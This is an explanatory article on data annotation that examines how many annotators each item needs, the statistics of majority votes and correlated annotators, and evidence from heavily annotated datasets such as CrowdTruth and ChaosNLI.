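# How many annotators each item needs, and whether their backgrounds should vary

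## The recommendation and the practice it challenges

Data annotation means labelling examples used to train or test a computer program. Annotators might give a diagnosis for each X-ray in a set, or decide whether each comment in an online collection is abusive. Because people disagree and make mistakes, the organisers of a dataset often ask several people to label the same example and keep the answer that most of them give. They usually ask three to five. In 2021, a group of Italian researchers advised asking at least twelve, and choosing people who differ in origin, culture and skills.

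An item is one thing to label, such as a comment, and an annotator (many papers say "rater") is a person who labels it. An item's panel is the group of annotators who label it, drawn from the pool of everyone the organisers recruited for the dataset. Researchers write N for the number of items and K for the number of annotators per item, so N times K is the number of judgements to pay for.

### From votes to a label

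Suppose the organisers of a dataset show five annotators an invented comment, "People like you should not be allowed to vote." Each annotator works alone, follows an instruction, and labels the comment toxic or not toxic. Three choose toxic and two choose not toxic. The dataset records the majority label, "toxic", and usually nothing else. When there are more than two options, the dataset records the most frequent answer, and the organisers need a rule for ties, such as a random draw. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) notes that organisers commonly average ratings given on a scale.

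Real datasets of this kind are large. Researchers at Stanford released one in 2021 with 107,620 social media comments. According to Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, five annotators rated each comment on a five-point scale from not toxic to extremely toxic, for a total of about 538,000 judgements.

One of the label's two uses is training. A developer shows a toxicity filter thousands of labeled comments and adjusts it until its outputs match the labels. A comment that three of five annotators called toxic gets the same label as one that all five called toxic. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) uses a similar pair of toxic comments to show what information the majority vote discards.

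In testing, the label serves as an answer key. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard comparison of two models, in which both produce an output for every item and accuracy is the share of outputs that match the majority label. If one of the three annotators had chosen differently, the majority label for the invented comment would be "not toxic", and a filter marked wrong on it would be marked right. One comment hardly affects accuracy, but many close votes in a test set can change which of two similar filters scores higher.

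Some researchers use alternatives to the majority label. The simplest is to keep the label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each answer (here 60% toxic, 40% not). *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited annotation in papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. In papers on socially charged language, half of the rating-scale tasks settled disagreement by majority vote and a quarter kept the distribution. But Fleisig and colleagues, citing a review by Barbara Plank, point out that even researchers who want to preserve disagreement still mostly test their models against a single aggregated label.

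### Three to five annotators, and where the number comes from

Korn and Welty, who work at Google Research, put the usual panel at one to five annotators per item. Pandita and colleagues say three to five. Neither paper counts datasets, and Korn and Welty also co-wrote the second, so the range is best read as an informed description of the field. Panels are small mostly to save money, since each additional annotator per item means paying for one more judgement on every item. For training data, small panels also have some research support. Homan and colleagues mention a 2014 study by Lin and others which concluded that labelling more items once each is better than labelling fewer items repeatedly.

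Pandita and colleagues trace the number to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008). Snow and colleagues tested whether untrained workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, could replace expert annotators. They collected ten labels for every item on five language tasks to see how quality changed as they added workers.

The figure closest to current practice comes from the task on emotions. Workers read 100 news headlines and scored each from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and from −100 to 100 for how negative or positive it was overall. For every group of one to ten workers, the researchers averaged the scores and calculated how closely the average tracked experts' scores. On average, it took four workers to track the experts as well as another expert did.

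The number of workers needed to match one expert varied widely around that average. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine, and even ten were not enough for fear. Quality also kept improving beyond four workers. Across the six emotions, the correlation with the experts was 0.589 for groups of four and 0.669 for groups of ten (a correlation of 1 would be perfect).

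In a separate experiment, Snow and colleagues trained a simple word-counting program on the 100 headlines and tested it on 900 others. For five of the seven ratings, a program trained on a single set of worker labels did better on average than one trained on a single expert's labels, so one worker per headline was typically enough for training.

None of this supports three to five annotators as a general rule. The emotion task averaged four workers' ratings on a numerical scale, whereas a toxicity panel votes between two options. The workers were judged against the performance of one expert, and it is unclear who the expert on toxicity would be. On a yes-or-no task in the same paper, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the majority vote of ten workers matched the expert labels 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% and 96% of items in earlier checks.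 Most importantly, Snow and colleagues were studying how to produce labels cheaply, largely so that programs could learn from them, and did not ask how many annotators a fair comparison of two models requires. Pandita and colleagues make this objection themselves, and in their simulations a comparison often needed more than ten annotators.

### Twelve annotators, and varied ones

Researchers who distrusted the majority label altogether challenged the use of small panels. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) argued for what they called perspectivism, the view that disagreement among annotators carries information and that datasets should collect it and often preserve it. "Ground truthing" means producing the labels that a system treats as true. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile published a revised version under the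 same title at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2023.

Their case extends beyond matters of taste such as toxicity. The 2021 version cites medical studies in which specialists agreed only weakly. When specialists graded ovarian cancer slides, for instance, their kappa score was 0.25, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The 2023 version adds a study in which 13 experts each diagnosed 427 radiological images, and no expert agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. A majority label may therefore reflect a view that no single annotator consistently holds.

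Both versions advise dataset builders to involve "enough raters". This can mean enough people to produce a statistically significant majority, such as "at least 12 raters for dichotomous tasks" (those with two possible labels, as in the toxicity example). It can also mean enough for the majority to reach "superhuman accuracy", given an estimate of how often the average annotator is right. This second criterion suits a diagnosis that a later biopsy can confirm, but it is hard to apply to the comment about voting, because there is nothing to check the annotators against.

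The 2021 version shows most clearly how the twelve labels would work in practice. It lists a "qualified majority" method for preparing training data, in which the organisers collect labels from at least twelve annotators and test whether the majority is statistically significant, meaning too large to be easily explained by chance. If it is, they keep the item with its majority label. Otherwise they discard it. The comment about voting would stay in the dataset if its labels split eleven to one, but not if they split seven to five. Both versions define a qualified majority more loosely than this, also accepting an "overwhelming" majority by whatever threshold the organisers choose.

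Separate advice covers who should label. Annotators should vary in origin, culture, expertise and skills, because different opinions can be a source of "richness" as well as noise. Neither version says how many groups a panel should include, or in what proportions. Fleisig and colleagues give a reason why the number of annotators and their backgrounds might need to be considered together. When few people label each item, it is less likely that any of them has the background the item calls for. For example, five annotators who have never heard a slur from a regional dialect may miss it. They also warn that recruiting varied annotators does little good if a majority vote then erases the minority's answers.

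Current practice on this second half is hard to check. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described the annotators in broad terms, such as "crowdworkers" or "students", for 90.4% of tasks, but reported their language proficiency for only 24.0%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also list age, gender, nationality and similar traits among the details that papers often omit. Reporting in the wider literature may be worse, since their sample favoured papers that focused on annotation.

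Perspectivism has a weak and a strong form, which differ in what happens to the labels after collection. In the weak form, the organisers gather many views and then reduce them to one label per item. They can do this by qualified majority or, according to the papers, by having experts discuss a case and agree on an answer. In the strong form, all the labels are kept for training or testing. A developer can enter three copies of the comment about voting labelled toxic and two labelled not toxic, or train the filter to predict the 60–40 split. The distinction between the forms is not sharp. The main text of the 2021 version calls copying items the easiest way to practise strong perspectivism, but its table of methods classes the same technique as weak.

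This distinction matters for the number twelve because the significance criterion belongs to the weak form. A builder who intends to keep every label does not need a significant majority. The two halves of the advice also conflict somewhat. If backgrounds influence judgements, a more varied panel will split more often on contested items, and the qualified-majority method will then discard more of them, losing the disagreement that perspectivists set out to preserve.

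Basile and colleagues concede three costs, which the 2023 version repeats:

- Several annotators per item take time and money, which may rule the approach out for large datasets or in fields such as medicine.
- Standard learning methods expect one label per item, so developers may need purpose-built ones.
- Testing becomes more complicated when there is no single correct answer to score against.

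The loss of discarded items is not on the list, although at a fixed budget it could be considerable.

Neither version reports an experiment comparing twelve annotators with five or twenty. Twelve appears as an example in brackets, and is a reasonable proposal that has yet to be tested. For the qualified-majority method, the 2021 version cites a 2020 paper by Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza and a 2016 article on inconsistent decisions by Daniel Kahneman and co-authors, while the 2023 version cites a different 2020 paper from Cabitza's group. Both versions acknowledge that the impact of some of their recommendations "must still be soundly evaluated".

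Fifteen is also given as a minimum, but both of these papers recommend twelve, and the figure of fifteen has no single identifiable source. Any case for it, like the case for twelve, has to rest on the arithmetic of majorities.

### Three meanings of "enough"

Whether five or twelve annotators are enough depends on what the panel has to produce. "Enough" can refer to at least three different requirements.

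The perspectivist papers recommend a significant majority. A majority is significant if a vote at least as lopsided would occur less than, say, 5% of the time when annotators had no view of the comment and each tossed a coin. Significance rules out pure chance as an explanation of the vote, but it doesn't show that the majority is right.

For an answer key to be dependable, its majority labels must be repeatable. A panel is large enough if a second panel of the same size, recruited from the same pool, would very probably choose the same label for the same comment. Otherwise, every model's score depends partly on which annotators happened to be available.

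A developer who keeps all the votes needs a stable distribution, one that more annotators would barely change. This is harder to get from a small panel. Five annotators can only report shares in steps of 20 percentage points, so a comment that 70% of the pool finds toxic will at best be recorded as 60% or 80% toxic. With twelve annotators, the steps are about 8 points.

A panel can satisfy one of these demands and fail another. If 95% of the pool would call a comment toxic, the majority of a three-person panel will call it toxic more than 99 times in 100, so the result is repeatable. But even a unanimous vote of three can't be significant at the 5% level, because three fair coins all land on the same side one time in four. If a comment instead divides the pool 52 to 48, a panel of two hundred will usually measure that split to within a few percentage points, but a second panel of the same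 size could easily produce the opposite majority.

All three demands also leave the annotator pool fixed. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew Research Center survey that found Mechanical Turk workers in the United States were disproportionately white and young. A second panel from such a pool may agree with the first on every comment, even if a panel recruited elsewhere would have voted differently on some of them. No increase in K can reveal that difference, so the advice to vary annotators needs its own evidence.

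## What probability theory says about majorities

If twelve people tossed coins to label the comment about voting, they would still produce a majority about three times in four, and occasionally a large one. Any argument for a particular panel size therefore starts with how large a majority coin tosses can plausibly produce.

### How lopsided a vote has to be

When K people each toss a fair coin, there are 2^K equally likely sequences of heads and tails. The number of sequences with exactly i tails is C(K, i), the number of ways to choose i people out of K. If d annotators dissent from the majority, the probability that coins would give a vote at least that lopsided is

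p = 2 × [C(K, 0) + C(K, 1) + … + C(K, d)] / 2^K

The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided. It counts lopsided votes for either label, because the organisers do not know in advance which label will win. The result is significant at the 5% level if p is below 0.05.

A unanimous panel of five fails this test. Only 2 of the 32 possible sequences are unanimous, so p = 0.0625, and no vote by five or fewer annotators can ever be significant. A unanimous panel of six passes, with p = 2/64, or about 0.031. Each further dissenter raises the minimum:

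| Dissenters | Smallest significant panel | Vote | p | p with one fewer in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6–0 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 9 | 8–1 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 12 | 10–2 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 15 | 12–3 | 0.035 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 17 | 13–4 | 0.049 | 0.077 |

Twelve is thus the smallest panel that can return a significant majority with two dissenters, and fifteen is the smallest that can do so with three. Adding a thirteenth or fourteenth annotator lowers the chance of a significant majority, because the panel can still have no more than two dissenters. If 80% of the pool would call a comment toxic, that chance is 56% with twelve annotators, 50% with thirteen, 45% with fourteen, and 65% with fifteen. At the stricter 1% level, twelve is the smallest panel that can have one dissenter, and fifteen is the smallest that can have two.

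This is a reconstruction of why somemight settle on twelve or fifteen, since Cabitza and colleagues give no derivation. An earlier paper from Cabitza's group counts against it. *The Elephant in the Machine* (2020) treated ten votes out of thirteen as a significant majority, which is correct only for a one-sided test, which counts lopsided votes in one direction (p = 0.046, against 0.092 for the two-sided test). The one-sided minimums are 5, 8, 11 and 13, which do not include twelve.

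The test also shows how much data the qualified-majority method would discard. With panels of twelve, it would keep 89% of items on which the pool divides 90:10, 56% of 80:20 items, 25% of 70:30 items and 9% of 60:40 items. The 60:40 items it kept would appear less divisive than they are, because at least ten of the twelve votes would agree. About one in thirty of these items would also carry the label that most of the pool would reject.

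When the labels are opinions, nobody thinks annotators choose at random, so passing the test shows only that the pool leans one way. A 7–5 vote that fails the test may accurately reflect a pool that is nearly evenly divided.

A dataset of 10,000 items requires 10,000 tests. If the pool were evenly divided on every item, panels of twelve would still find a significant majority on about 390 of them by chance. Few datasets are that contested, so 390 is a worst case. But a builder who wanted at most a 5% chance of even one false positive would need much stronger evidence on each item. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, and even a unanimous panel would then need nineteen members to reach significance.

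### Whether a second panel would agree

For an answer key, the more useful calculation starts from how the pool divides. Let s be the share of the pool that would choose the more popular label. If the organisers draw an odd number K of annotators at random, the chance that the panel's majority matches the pool's is

M = the sum of C(K, h) × s^h × (1 − s)^(K − h), for every h from (K + 1)/2 to K

Each term is the probability that exactly h members choose the more popular label, and the sum covers every h that gives that label a majority. Two separate panels agree when both match the pool or neither does, which has probability M² + (1 − M)².

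| How the pool divides | One panel of 15 matches the pool | Two panels of 15 agree | Annotators needed for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 65% | 55% | about 270 |
| 60:40 | 79% | 66% | about 65 |
| 70:30 | 95% | 90% | about 15 |
| 80:20 | over 99% | 99% | 7 |

A good approximation for the last column is K ≈ 2.7 × s(1 − s)/(s − 0.5)². The pool's lean, s − 0.5, is squared, so an item with half the lean needs roughly four times as many annotators. Requiring two panels to agree with each other 95% of the time is stricter and raises the 2.7 to 3.8, so a 60:40 item needs about 90 annotators.

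Increasing a panel from five annotators to fifteen makes labels on contested items only a little more consistent. If the annotator pool splits 60:40 on a comment, the larger panel size raises the chance that two panels agree from 57% to 66% but triples the cost. If the pool splits 80:20, five annotators already match the pool's majority 94% of the time. The benefit of larger panels therefore depends on how many of a dataset's items fall between these cases, which can't be derived from probability theory.

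Averages are easier to handle than majorities. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, repeated the annotation of WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people rate for similarity from 1 to 10. They collected two rounds of thirteen ratings per pair and measured agreement between the rounds with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read in the same way as kappa. Alpha was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of thirteen.

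The century-old Spearman–Brown formula predicts this improvement. If R is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of K ratings is KR/(1 + (K − 1)R). With R = 0.574, the average of five annotators' ratings should have a reliability of about 0.87. Wong and Paritosh found that the formula matched their results closely even when they estimated R from only two ratings per pair, so a builder can run a small pilot to predict how reliable average ratings will be. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent formula for majority votes on two-way labels and listed this as an open problem.

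For a label distribution, the standard error of a recorded share measures how far that share typically is from the pool's share. With K annotators and a pool share of s, it equals √(s(1 − s)/K). For a 70:30 item, it is about 20 percentage points with five annotators, 13 with twelve and 6 with fifty. Twelve annotators can distinguish a comment that nearly everyone finds toxic from one that divides the pool, but they can't reliably tell 60% from 75%.

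Panels with an even number of annotators can tie. Twelve annotators tie 18% of the time on an item that splits the pool 60:40. If a coin toss settles ties, the majority of twelve matches the pool's majority exactly as often as the majority of eleven does. The twelfth vote matters only when the other eleven split 6–5, and it is then equally likely to turn a matching majority or a mismatched one into a tie. So twelve makes sense for a significance test, but eleven or thirteen is better for a builder who only wants the majority label.

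With three or more labels, odd panels can tie too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models choose among three labels, and up to 1.1% of items ended in a tie. Extra labels can also split a majority into smaller groups. Suppose 60% of a pool finds a comment toxic, but the form offers three labels, and 35% choose "insult", 25% "threat" and 40% "not toxic". The most common answer is then "not toxic", five points ahead of "insult". A panel would need around 800 members to reproduce that result 95% of the time, compared with 65 for a vote between "toxic" and "not toxic".

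### Annotators who are usually right

Some items have a correct answer, such as whether a knee scan shows an abnormality. The French mathematician Condorcet analysed votes on such questions in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that voters judge independently and that each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Under those assumptions, the majority of an odd-sized panel becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching certainty. The formula for M still applies, with s now standing for the accuracy of a single annotator. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.896 for a panel of three, 0.942 for five, 0.967 for seven and 0.996 for fifteen.

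*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves the increase by adding two voters at a time. The new voters can change the outcome only if the existing panel was split by a single vote and both side with the minority. If annotators are each 80% accurate, the chance that a majority of three is wrong by one vote and two more annotators correct it is 0.096 × 0.64, or 0.061. The chance that the majority is right by one vote and two more annotators overturn it is 0.384 × 0.04, or 0.015. The difference, 0.046, is the gain in accuracy from 0.896 with three annotators to 0.942 with five. At every panel size, two more annotators are four times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a right one, because each annotator is four times as likely to be right as wrong. If annotators are right less than half the time, they are more likely to overturn a right majority than to correct a wrong one,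 so larger panels do worse.

Cabitza's group used this reasoning in *The Elephant in the Machine* (2020). Assuming that medical experts are right 80 to 90% of the time, they concluded that about seven annotators are enough for a highly accurate majority on a two-way task. They added that this holds only if the annotators' errors are uncorrelated and their accuracy is known, which is seldom the case. The group's 2021 figure of twelve does not contradict this, because it applies to a different goal, a statistically significant majority with two dissenters.

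The same paper warns that panels of fewer than ten often decide by a single vote. It puts the frequency at 75% for three annotators, 63% for five and 55% for seven, which is correct if each vote is a coin toss. If annotators were independently right 80% of the time, a single vote would decide only 48%, 26% and 14% of cases. The warning therefore fits items that divide annotators about evenly, but overstates the problem for routine items.

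*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) analyzes majority votes among independent voters who all have the same accuracy, a. If both answers are equally likely at the outset, the chance that the majority is right is 1/(1 + ((1 − a)/a)^m), where m is the number of votes by which it leads. At 80% accuracy, a lead of one vote gives 80%, a lead of two gives 94% and a lead of three gives 98.5%. A 9–6 majority is as likely to be right as a 3–0 majority, because opposing votes cancel out.

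A 3–0 vote is not statistically significant by the coin test, but it is very probably right when the annotators' skill is known. Sasahara and colleagues also caution that a narrow majority is less reliable than the overall accuracy suggests. Fourteen voters who are each 70% accurate reach the right majority 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8–6.

Large panels also look more divided than small ones, even when their annotators are equally accurate. Sasahara and colleagues count a panel as visibly split when each side has at least two votes. By their formula, annotators who are 80% accurate split 26% of the time in panels of five and 73% in panels of twelve. A panel of twenty annotators who are 90% accurate is split about 61% of the time, even though its majority is almost certain to be right. If a builder moves from five annotators to twelve and sees more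 disagreement, the added annotators are not necessarily less accurate.

Small panels can hide disagreement. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2021) point out that three annotators choosing between two labels always produce a majority, which can give researchers false confidence. In their online hate dataset, the share of items on which everyone agreed fell from 28.4% with three annotators to 19.5% with nine. Some decline was unavoidable, because an added annotator can break a panel's unanimity but can't restore it.

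### Thirteen radiologists and 417 knee scans

*The Elephant in the Machine* also reports a test in which thirteen radiologists judged whether each of 417 knee MRI scans was normal or abnormal. Measured against the labels supplied with the dataset, a radiologist was right 81% of the time on average, and the majority was wrong on 61 scans. If the radiologists' errors had been independent, the majority would have been wrong on about two scans (0.5%).

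In 25 of those 61 cases, at least ten of the thirteen radiologists chose the wrong label. Independent experts with this accuracy would almost never produce such a vote. The reference labels may be wrong in a few of the 61 cases, but they would have to be wrong in a great many to explain so many lopsided votes.

A large majority was still informative. At least ten radiologists agreed on 322 scans, and about 8% of those majorities were wrong, compared with more than a third of the narrower ones. Discarding items without a qualified majority would therefore have greatly reduced the error rate in this dataset, though it would have stayed far higher than the p-values might suggest.

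The reason is that some scans are easy for everyone and others mislead most of the people who read them, which an average accuracy of 81% doesn't show. Suppose annotators are right 95% of the time on seven items in ten, and 45% of the time on the other three. Their average accuracy is 80%, as in the textbook case. But three-person majorities would be right 82% of the time and fifteen-person majorities only 80%, because larger panels are more likely to choose the wrong answer on the hard items. A builder who assumed that every item was equally difficult would have expected fifteen-person majorities to be right 99.6% of the time.

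In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List point out that Condorcet's theorem assumes the truth is the only common cause of the votes, whereas jurors all respond to the same evidence, which may mislead them. Annotators share evidence too. When several radiologists read the same scan, another opinion can correct a careless reading but cannot make the image clearer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann call both of Condorcet's conclusions controversial and note that some later theorems support using a finite and possibly small group.

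### Fifteen annotators who count as six

Statisticians often summarise this dependence with a correlation, r, between pairs of annotators. It is 0 if one annotator's error reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err together. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets out the standard calculation. If a single vote has variance v, the average of K independent votes has variance v/K. With correlation r between every pair, the variance is v(1 + (K − 1)r)/K. Setting this equal to the variance of a smaller, independent panel gives that panel's size:

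effective panel size = K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, five annotators count as 3.6 independent ones, twelve as 5.7 and fifteen as 6.25, so tripling the panel from five to fifteen adds the equivalent of fewer than three independent annotators. A hundred count as only 9.2, and no panel can count as more than 1/r, which is ten here.

The Spearman–Brown formula has the same denominator, but it uses the correlation between ratings, which is desirable because it arises when annotators respond to real differences between word pairs. Here, r measures how much annotators share mistakes.

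An r of 0.1 is plausible for people. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on three sets of language-reasoning items, which corresponds to an r between about 0.08 and 0.16. The estimate comes from drawing labels at random from the pooled answers of 100 annotators per item, so it includes the correlation that hard items create but not the correlation from anything particular annotators share, such as a dialect or a profession. A uniform group could therefore have a higher r.

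The correlation among Kohli's nine language models was much stronger. On one dataset it averaged 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while independent voters with the same error patterns were predicted to be right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

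Effective size is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it in a bell-curve approximation, which gives a majority accuracy of about 97% for fifteen annotators with 80% accuracy and a correlation of r = 0.1, compared with 99.6% if they were independent. But *The Phases of Hierarchy* gives a counterexample that shows effective size does not determine majority accuracy. Suppose that all the annotators copy one vote on 10% of occasions and judge independently on the rest. The correlation is again 0.1, but fifteen annotators reach 97.6%. Adding more annotators can never raise the majority's accuracy above 98%, whereas the bell-curve approximation has a limit of about 99%.

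The pattern of dependence matters as well as its strength. Kaniovski (2008) proved that in one model of correlated juries, adding jurors can reduce accuracy until the jury reaches a certain size and improve it only after that. In the same model, positive correlation lowers a jury's accuracy and negative correlation raises it.

### What a varied pool changes

These results give a mathematical reason to vary annotators' backgrounds, at least where there is a right answer. *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023) notes that experts with a common sociocultural background may share a bias. Its example has three algorithms, two of which are clones. The median of the three scores is always the clones' score, so the independent algorithm has no effect on it.

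Suppose that the votes of two annotators have a correlation of 0.2 if they share a background and 0.05 if they don't. A panel of twelve people from one background is then equivalent to 3.75 independent votes, while a panel of four people from each of three backgrounds is equivalent to 6. The varied panel gives 60% more independent votes at the same cost per judgement, provided that the three groups are about equally accurate. Adding a less accurate group could cancel the gain.

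The backgrounds must also produce different mistakes. Kohli's nine models came from seven developers, but models from different developers were almost as correlated (0.39) as models from the same one (about 0.44). If an item misleads everyone, no mixture of annotators will help. Variety helps most when an item confuses one group but is clear to another, such as a slur from a regional dialect, although enough annotators must still recognise it to carry the vote.

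Matters of opinion are different, because there may be no mistake to correct. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another find a comment toxic. The majority of a fifteen-person panel from the first group will choose "toxic" 95% of the time, and the majority of a same-sized panel from the second will choose "not toxic" just as often. If annotators are drawn from a pool with equal numbers of both groups, the two labels are equally likely to win at any panel size. Mixing the groups changes whose views are sampled, so the panel represents more people but its answer is less repeatable.

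Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, offer a way to separate the two effects. They treat the average judgement in a population as the target, and a panel as a small sample of that population. Annotators weigh the features of a comment differently and have different thresholds for calling it toxic. These differences create random error, which larger panels reduce. But annotators may also react to something the organisers want them to ignore, such as the ethnicity of the person in a profile picture. The population's average is then biased, and a larger panel only measures that biased average more precisely.

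Narimanzadeh and colleagues found in simulations that a majority vote can make such a bias worse. Suppose 45% of a pool of annotators would call a certain comment toxic, and 55% would do so if the profile picture showed someone from a minority. The picture makes a difference of 10 percentage points among individual annotators. If the label is instead decided by majority vote within the same pool, the difference grows to 19 points with five annotators and 31 with fifteen. Recruiting people who do not share the reaction would bring the 55% down.

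## Subsampling heavily annotated datasets: when more annotators stop changing the result

The formulas for majorities require knowing how the pool of annotators divides on each item, which a dataset's organisers don't know before they collect labels. A few research groups have paid for dozens of labels per item. These labels show how real items divide people, and researchers can also test more directly how much the number of annotators matters, by discarding most of the labels and seeing how much the result changes.

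### How subsampling works

Suppose 100 annotators have labelled every item in a dataset. A researcher picks five of each item's labels at random and calculates a result from them, such as the majority label, the label distribution or the accuracy of a model trained on them. One draw may be unrepresentative, so the researcher repeats this many times and averages the results, then does the same with ten, twenty and fifty labels per item. The result usually changes quickly at first, then levels off at a point called saturation, after which more annotators barely change it.

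The point at which more annotators barely change the result depends on the threshold chosen. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson resampled the labels from three Mechanical Turk tasks and used segmented regression, which fits joined straight lines to a curve and locates the bend. They estimated that the best number of workers was 10 or 11, regardless of the task or payment scheme. The bend marks where each extra worker begins to help less, so the error can keep falling after it.

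Subsampling makes large panels look more accurate than they are, because the draws are compared against the same labels they come from. A draw of all 100 labels always matches the full panel, even if another hundred annotators would have answered differently. On an item that divides people 70:30, the split among fifty labels drawn from the hundred typically differs from the split among all hundred by about 4.6 percentage points. The split among fifty new annotators would typically differ from the split in the wider annotator pool by 6.5 points.

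Some heavily annotated datasets also record only vote counts, so researchers can't draw labels from the same five people for every item. In a real project, a small team may label everything, and a strict annotator on that team will push every item in the same direction. Random draws from vote counts can't reproduce this shared bias.

### The CrowdTruth experiments

Researchers at VU University Amsterdam, IBM and Google developed CrowdTruth in the 2010s as a method for scoring every answer annotators give. It was an early challenge to small panels. Suppose ten people describe a sound: five write "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", one "echo" and one "loud". Each answer's score is its count divided by the square root of the sum of the squared counts, so "animal" gets 5/√40, or 0.79, and "dog barking" gets 0.47. The organisers keep every answer above a threshold, whereas a majority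 vote would keep only "animal".

Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, applied the method to four tasks and measured quality by F1 for different numbers of workers. F1 combines precision (the share of kept answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that are kept).

| Task | Items | Workers per item | Possible answers | Where F1 levels off |
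|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relation in a sentence | 975 | 15 | Fixed list | About 8 workers |
| News event in a tweet | 3,019 | 7 | Fixed list | About 5 workers |
| Words in a sentence that describe events | 200 | 15 | Any word in the sentence | About 10 workers |
| Keywords for a sound | 284 | 10 | Anything | Still rising after 10 |

These figures are rough. Each tweet had only seven workers, so the evidence for a plateau at five comes from adding just two more. The answer key also depended partly on the crowd, because the researchers accepted any answer on which the experts and the full crowd agreed. One researcher settled the remaining cases. Part of the improvement with more workers may therefore reflect larger panels resembling the full crowd more closely.

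Open-ended tasks need more annotators before the results stop changing, because new annotators can keep adding right answers. One worker tagged a sound as a balloon popping and another tagged it as a gunshot, and the researchers thought both were reasonable. After removing careless workers, they accepted every remaining keyword, so precision was perfect and F1 could rise only as workers thought of more keywords. If one person in twenty would think of a particular keyword, a group of ten workers will miss it 60% of the time. The task on event words falls in between, because workers could choose any words in the sentence but no others.

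More workers helped mainly because CrowdTruth kept the less popular answers. On event words, its best F1 was 0.956, while a majority vote reached 0.544. Adding workers helped the majority vote less on the open-ended tasks, because the workers' votes were spread over many answers.

### Whether disagreement fades with more labels

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested whether annotators disagree only through carelessness, in which case their votes would scatter around one true answer and more labels would estimate that answer more precisely. The study used natural language inference, where people judge whether one sentence follows from another. It took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 annotators per pair to move a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Removing unreliable annotators and unusable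 pairs left 496 pairs with an average of 39 labels each.

For each pair, they set ten labels aside and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, the shape expected if labels scatter around one true answer. The other could combine several bell curves if the labels formed clusters. If the clusters were accidents of sampling, the more flexible model should have predicted the ten unseen labels no better than the single curve.

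Most pairs had a single cluster, but in 20% of all pairs a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight. For instance, annotators disagreed over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Where the models differed, the one with several clusters usually predicted the unseen labels better. The disagreement on these pairs was therefore reproducible, at least among annotators recruited in the same way.

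Giving annotators more context did not reduce their disagreement either. In a follow-up, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked annotators to judge single words, sentences or paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. They called the result exploratory because longer texts are also more tiring to read.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected a larger dataset, ChaosNLI, with 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. Most of the items came from two standard test sets, SNLI and MNLI, in which annotators decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. From these sets, the researchers chose items on which only three of the five original labels agreed. The remaining 1,532 items came from a set called αNLI, in which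 annotators choose which of two explanations better connects the beginning and end of a story, and originally had one label each.

Disagreement persisted on many items. One SNLI item described a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, and annotators judged whether it followed that the person was "falling to safety". The original panel had voted three to two that it did, but the new annotators split 50 to 50. There was some disagreement even on items where the original five votes were unanimous. When Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 such SNLI items, the average entropy, a measure of how evenly votes are spread, was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the contested SNLI items. Full agreement would have given 0.

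The majority of 100 often overturned the original label:

| Items | Original labels per item | Majority of 100 differs from the original label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, three-to-two votes only | 5 | 25% |
| MNLI, three-to-two votes only | 5 | 32% |
| αNLI, all items | 1 | 11% |

The SNLI and MNLI rates apply only to items with the closest votes a panel of five usually produces. The overturned labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full test sets, which have about 10,000 items each. These are minimums, because nobody relabelled the other items. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who did not select for close votes, found that their annotators' majority label differed from the original on 21% to 35% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Some of that gap comes from converting slider positions into categories.

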